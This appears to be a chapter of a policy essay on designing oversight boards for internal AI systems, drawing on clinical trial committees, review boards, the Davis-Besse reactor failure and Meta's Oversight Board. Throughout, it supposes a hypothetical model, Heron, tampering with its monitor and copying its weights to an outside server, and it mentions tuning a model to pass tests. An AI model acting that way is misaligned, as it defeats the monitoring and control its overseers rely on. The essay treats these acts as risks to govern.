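An oversight board for internal AI use could set a similar rule before staff get access to a system. Suppose reviewers check 600 of the tasks that Heron, the hypothetical research model from earlier examples, performs in its first week, and the board suspends Heron if it tampers with its monitor in at least three of them. The board would suspend Heron by mistake about 2% of the time if its true rate of tampering is 0.1%, and would suspend it about 94% of the time if the true rate is 1%. Agreeing on the number beforehand would make it harder for the head of research to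 argue, after the third case, that three isn't many. The board should still be able to act on a single very serious event, such as Heron copying its weights to an outside server.

The comparison with clinical trials has limits. Everyone in a trial can agree on whether a patient has died, but staff could argue at length over whether Heron tampered with its monitor or merely triggered a bug. A trial also has a comparison group and a treatment that mostly stays the same, while Heron may change every week.

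A company also couldn't hide Heron's behavior from the people who use Heron every day. But it could keep some test results from the team that trains the model, so that the team can't adjust it to pass those tests.

A board should also make sure that a halt stops the dangerous activity. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes a committee that monitored a safety study of drugs already on the market. Ending the study would not have protected patients, because doctors could keep prescribing the drugs. The committee could instead recommend an early report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Similarly, canceling a worrying test of Heron would achieve nothing if 400 researchers kept using it.

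### Review boards that depend on the people they review

Institutional review boards have more formal power than monitoring committees. In the United States, most federally funded research on people, and most trials of drugs and medical devices, cannot begin until one of these boards approves the plan. A board needs at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. It can approve a study, refuse it or require changes, and must review riskier studies again at least once a year.

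Many boards belong to the university or hospital whose research they review. Others are independent companies that charge for reviews. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested three of these companies with an invented medical device. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the GAO's fake proposal to implant the device in women after surgery, supported by a counterfeit medical license and a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device.

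One board approved the plan by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe", and nobody had checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of the clearance. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the fake license. The investigators had chosen companies with relatively light paperwork, so one approval in three doesn't show how often such boards fail. But identical rules can clearly produce very different reviews, and a company could look for the least demanding board.

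The investigators also created a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies inquired. The health department registered the fake board without checking whether its information was true. At the time, three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month.

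The real board that approved the device later closed, but commercial review kept growing. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the share of reviews of certain drug research done by independent boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of that share.

Independent boards are attractive partly because they are faster. In GAO's small sample, two of them took about three weeks to give final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Some of that speed is useful, since it comes from meeting more often and having more staff. But most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed could weaken protection for the people in the studies.

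Boards inside institutions also have conflicts of interest. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions who had such conflicts. Although the rules barred them from taking part in reviews of the studies concerned, a quarter had voted on one, and 32% had not always left the room during the discussion.

Government inspectors can catch some of these problems, but they visit few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections averaged about seven, and at that rate it would need more than 200 years to visit each of the 1,641 organizations it oversaw. The office can also be slow to reach a conclusion. In 2013, it found that parents' consent forms for a trial of oxygen levels in premature babies had left out a higher risk of death, but the trial had ended in 2009.

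GAO made four recommendations, and three were still open in December 2025. The FDA had found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. GAO reports that the FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years.

Nobody has established how well the boards protect people. An approved study that harms nobody might have been safe without review, and a refused study produces no evidence about what would have happened. An AI oversight board would face the same difficulty, but submitting mock research plans, a method GAO suggests, could help. A company could give its oversight board a fictitious system card with a serious flaw, such as a monitor that doesn't cover one of Heron's tools. Someone outside both the board and the IDT would need to prepare it. If the board approved the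 fictitious system, it would learn of a weakness in its review without putting anyone at risk.

Approval before use, conditions on that approval and regular renewal all transfer well to internal AI systems. The main thing to avoid is competition among reviewers, because if companies can choose and pay outside boards or auditors, those that promise quick approval may win the most work. A public body could assign reviewers, or companies could at least commit to one reviewer for several years.

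The other large difference is consent. People in a medical study normally agree to take part and can leave, but outsiders whom an internal AI system might harm don't know it exists. An oversight board would therefore have to consider their interests without hearing from them.

Institutional biosafety committees do similar work for experiments with altered genetic material. Guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) require at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to the institution. Institutions that receive NIH money for this research must follow the guidelines, but they are generally voluntary for private companies that receive none. Most proposals for AI oversight boards would also let companies choose whether to have one.

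### How corrosion got past every reviewer at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had several layers of review and a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that could close it. On March 5, 2002, plant staff found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel after a nozzle they had been repairing tipped to one side. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, leaking coolant containing boric acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which was never meant for that purpose, held back the reactor's pressure.

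There had been warnings for years. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, reconstructed them in a presentation by Myers and Loehlein (2002), in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes*:

| Who could have intervened | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Boric acid on the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Left deposits in place, and closed the 1996 report after almost three years |
| Plant managers | Filters that staff normally changed monthly needed changing as often as every day or two | Installed extra filters to remove the rust |
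| Quality assurance staff | The same reports and symptoms | Little sign of involvement |
| Safety review board | A reassuring account of the rust in July 1999 | Not recorded |
| NRC | Cracked nozzles at similar plants in 2001 | Prepared a shutdown order, then dropped it |

Nuclear safety review boards usually combine company managers with outside experts and advise the plant's executives. At Davis-Besse, engineers had attributed rust on the filters to Magnaflux, an iron-based powder used to find cracks in metal. In July 1999, the plant's review board was told that cleaning would soon be needed less often because the level of Magnaflux was falling. That November, an independent laboratory found that the particles had probably come from a steam leak. The company's timeline doesn't record anyone telling the board about this result.

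Most of the reviewers at Davis-Besse relied on explanations from the same engineers, so their reviews were not independent. Five independent reviewers who each catch 80% of serious problems would all miss only about one in 3,000, but reviewers who share a source can all miss the same problem. An AI company with an IDT, an oversight board and a committee of directors could have this weakness if all three relied on the IDT's summary. Sending outside test results directly to the board would help, as long as the board kept receiving them after it made its decision.

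Production pressure affected how people interpreted the warnings. Myers and Loehlein concluded that from the mid-1990s, managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. Senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety, and staff treated problems as minor unless someone proved otherwise. Cleaning the lid took time during shutdowns, and NRC investigators found that the schedule influenced how much of it staff cleaned. A dangerous hole could develop in the reactor without anyone deciding to accept it, because many people put off an inconvenient job.

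The same pressure affected the regulator. In 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have cracked nozzles to inspect them by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown the following spring, so the NRC began preparing an order to close the plant. After the company supplied more information, the NRC let the plant run until February 16, 2002, with extra precautions. In 2006 the company acknowledged that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the later date, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

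The delay let the company run the plant for 47 more days, but the plant then stayed closed for about two years, so putting production first also hurt production.

Better evidence had been available. Tests had shown that boric acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year, or eight inches over the plant's two-year operating cycle, which is more than the thickness of the lid. Some NRC staff knew of these tests, but many did not. The agency had also accepted the industry's assurance that inspections would find a leak before it did serious damage, without checking how well plants carried out those inspections. The investigators made 51 recommendations to the agency itself, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

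Even so, the NRC made a difference. As a condition of the later date, it required a thorough inspection of every nozzle, which led to the discovery. After the plant reopened, the NRC reviewed 20 outside assessments and was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had fixed its organizational problems. By contrast, when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it was to decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

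FirstEnergy's investigation also raises the question of who should examine a failure. The *Root Cause Analysis Report* by FENOC, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that operated the plant, lists a member of the company's nuclear review board among those who assessed management's decisions. That person may not have been on the board in 1999, but the board was among the bodies that failed to find the problem. An AI oversight board would have the same conflict of interest if it investigated harm from a system it had approved.

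Nuclear engineers could measure the hole and calculate how fast acid dissolves steel. A board reviewing Heron would have much less to measure, and no agency would be ready to shut the system down. The board would therefore need to treat small, unexplained changes more seriously than Davis-Besse's operator did. If the monitor suddenly raised ten times as many alerts, someone should have to find the cause by a fixed date, and the IDT shouldn't simply adjust the monitor to raise fewer. If nobody finds the cause by then, Heron should lose permissions.

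### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest example of a technology company agreeing to obey outsiders. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether to keep or remove a particular post, unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the board's advice on Meta's general rules, but it does not have to follow that advice.

Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and committed another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays a separate company, which employs the board's staff. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to add more. An AI developer could reduce this problem by committing to replace each year's spending several years in advance, so that a dispute today couldn't affect next year's budget.

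The board has since gained more say over how it spends the money. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* says the co-chairs have joined the managers of the company that runs the board.

The board made both kinds of decision in September 2026. It ordered Meta to remove deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It also made nine recommendations, which Meta could reject. Meta had originally left the councillor's video up, but the board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*).

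Yoshino and Lemos report that the board had issued more than 200 binding decisions by July 2026, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations in whole or in part. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a similar figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, but this includes work still in progress and things Meta reported it was already doing. The board does ask for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, according to the same report.

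Meta's own reports give a less finished picture. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. An appendix from Meta lists the status of 89 of them:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

The appendix covers only some of the recommendations, so the 24% is not an overall completion rate. But "adopted" can clearly mean promised as well as finished. If an AI oversight board asks for a new monitor on Heron, it should count the request as met only after a tester has tried to get around the monitor.

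On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking program in the United States with notes that users write to correct misleading posts. It would also loosen its rules on hateful content, including for some posts about immigration and gender. These were among the most important changes to Meta's policies since the board began work, and Meta did not need the board's approval for any of them.

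In April the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. On the same day, it overruled Meta's original decisions to leave up three posts that supported violence during Britain's 2024 riots. So the board could still have individual posts removed, while Meta changed the rules for billions of others. In March 2026 the board warned of human rights risks in Meta's plans to extend the user-written notes worldwide.

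Meta kept funding the board and remained bound by its rulings, and some users who appealed got a different result, so the changes don't show that the board is useless. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, the board has acknowledged frustrations but credits itself with making Meta more transparent and accountable.

Another dispute shows how much such a board depends on information. In October 2026 the co-chairs criticized Meta's handling of an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump and of content about Brazil's election. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches. Outsiders can see that an account has disappeared, but they need access to Meta's systems to establish whether a glitch was responsible.

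Meta's record on binding rulings is encouraging, but the company gives up very little by following them. Removing one video doesn't delay a product or help a competitor, whereas the halt in the earlier example cost $140 million. Meta's board would also be too slow for internal systems unless it normally used its faster procedure. An ordinary case can take about 90 days, although the board can decide an urgent one in as little as 48 hours.

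The difference between a board's power over individual cases and its power over general rules matters most for the design of an AI board. Suppose the board could order the company to turn Heron off but could only advise on the internal usage policy. Management could obey the order, loosen the policy the next day and give the same permissions to Heron's successor. The board would then have to find and halt each new system separately. Apollo's proposal avoids this by having the board write the usage policy. A company unwilling to go that far could at least agree not to loosen the policy without the board's approval.
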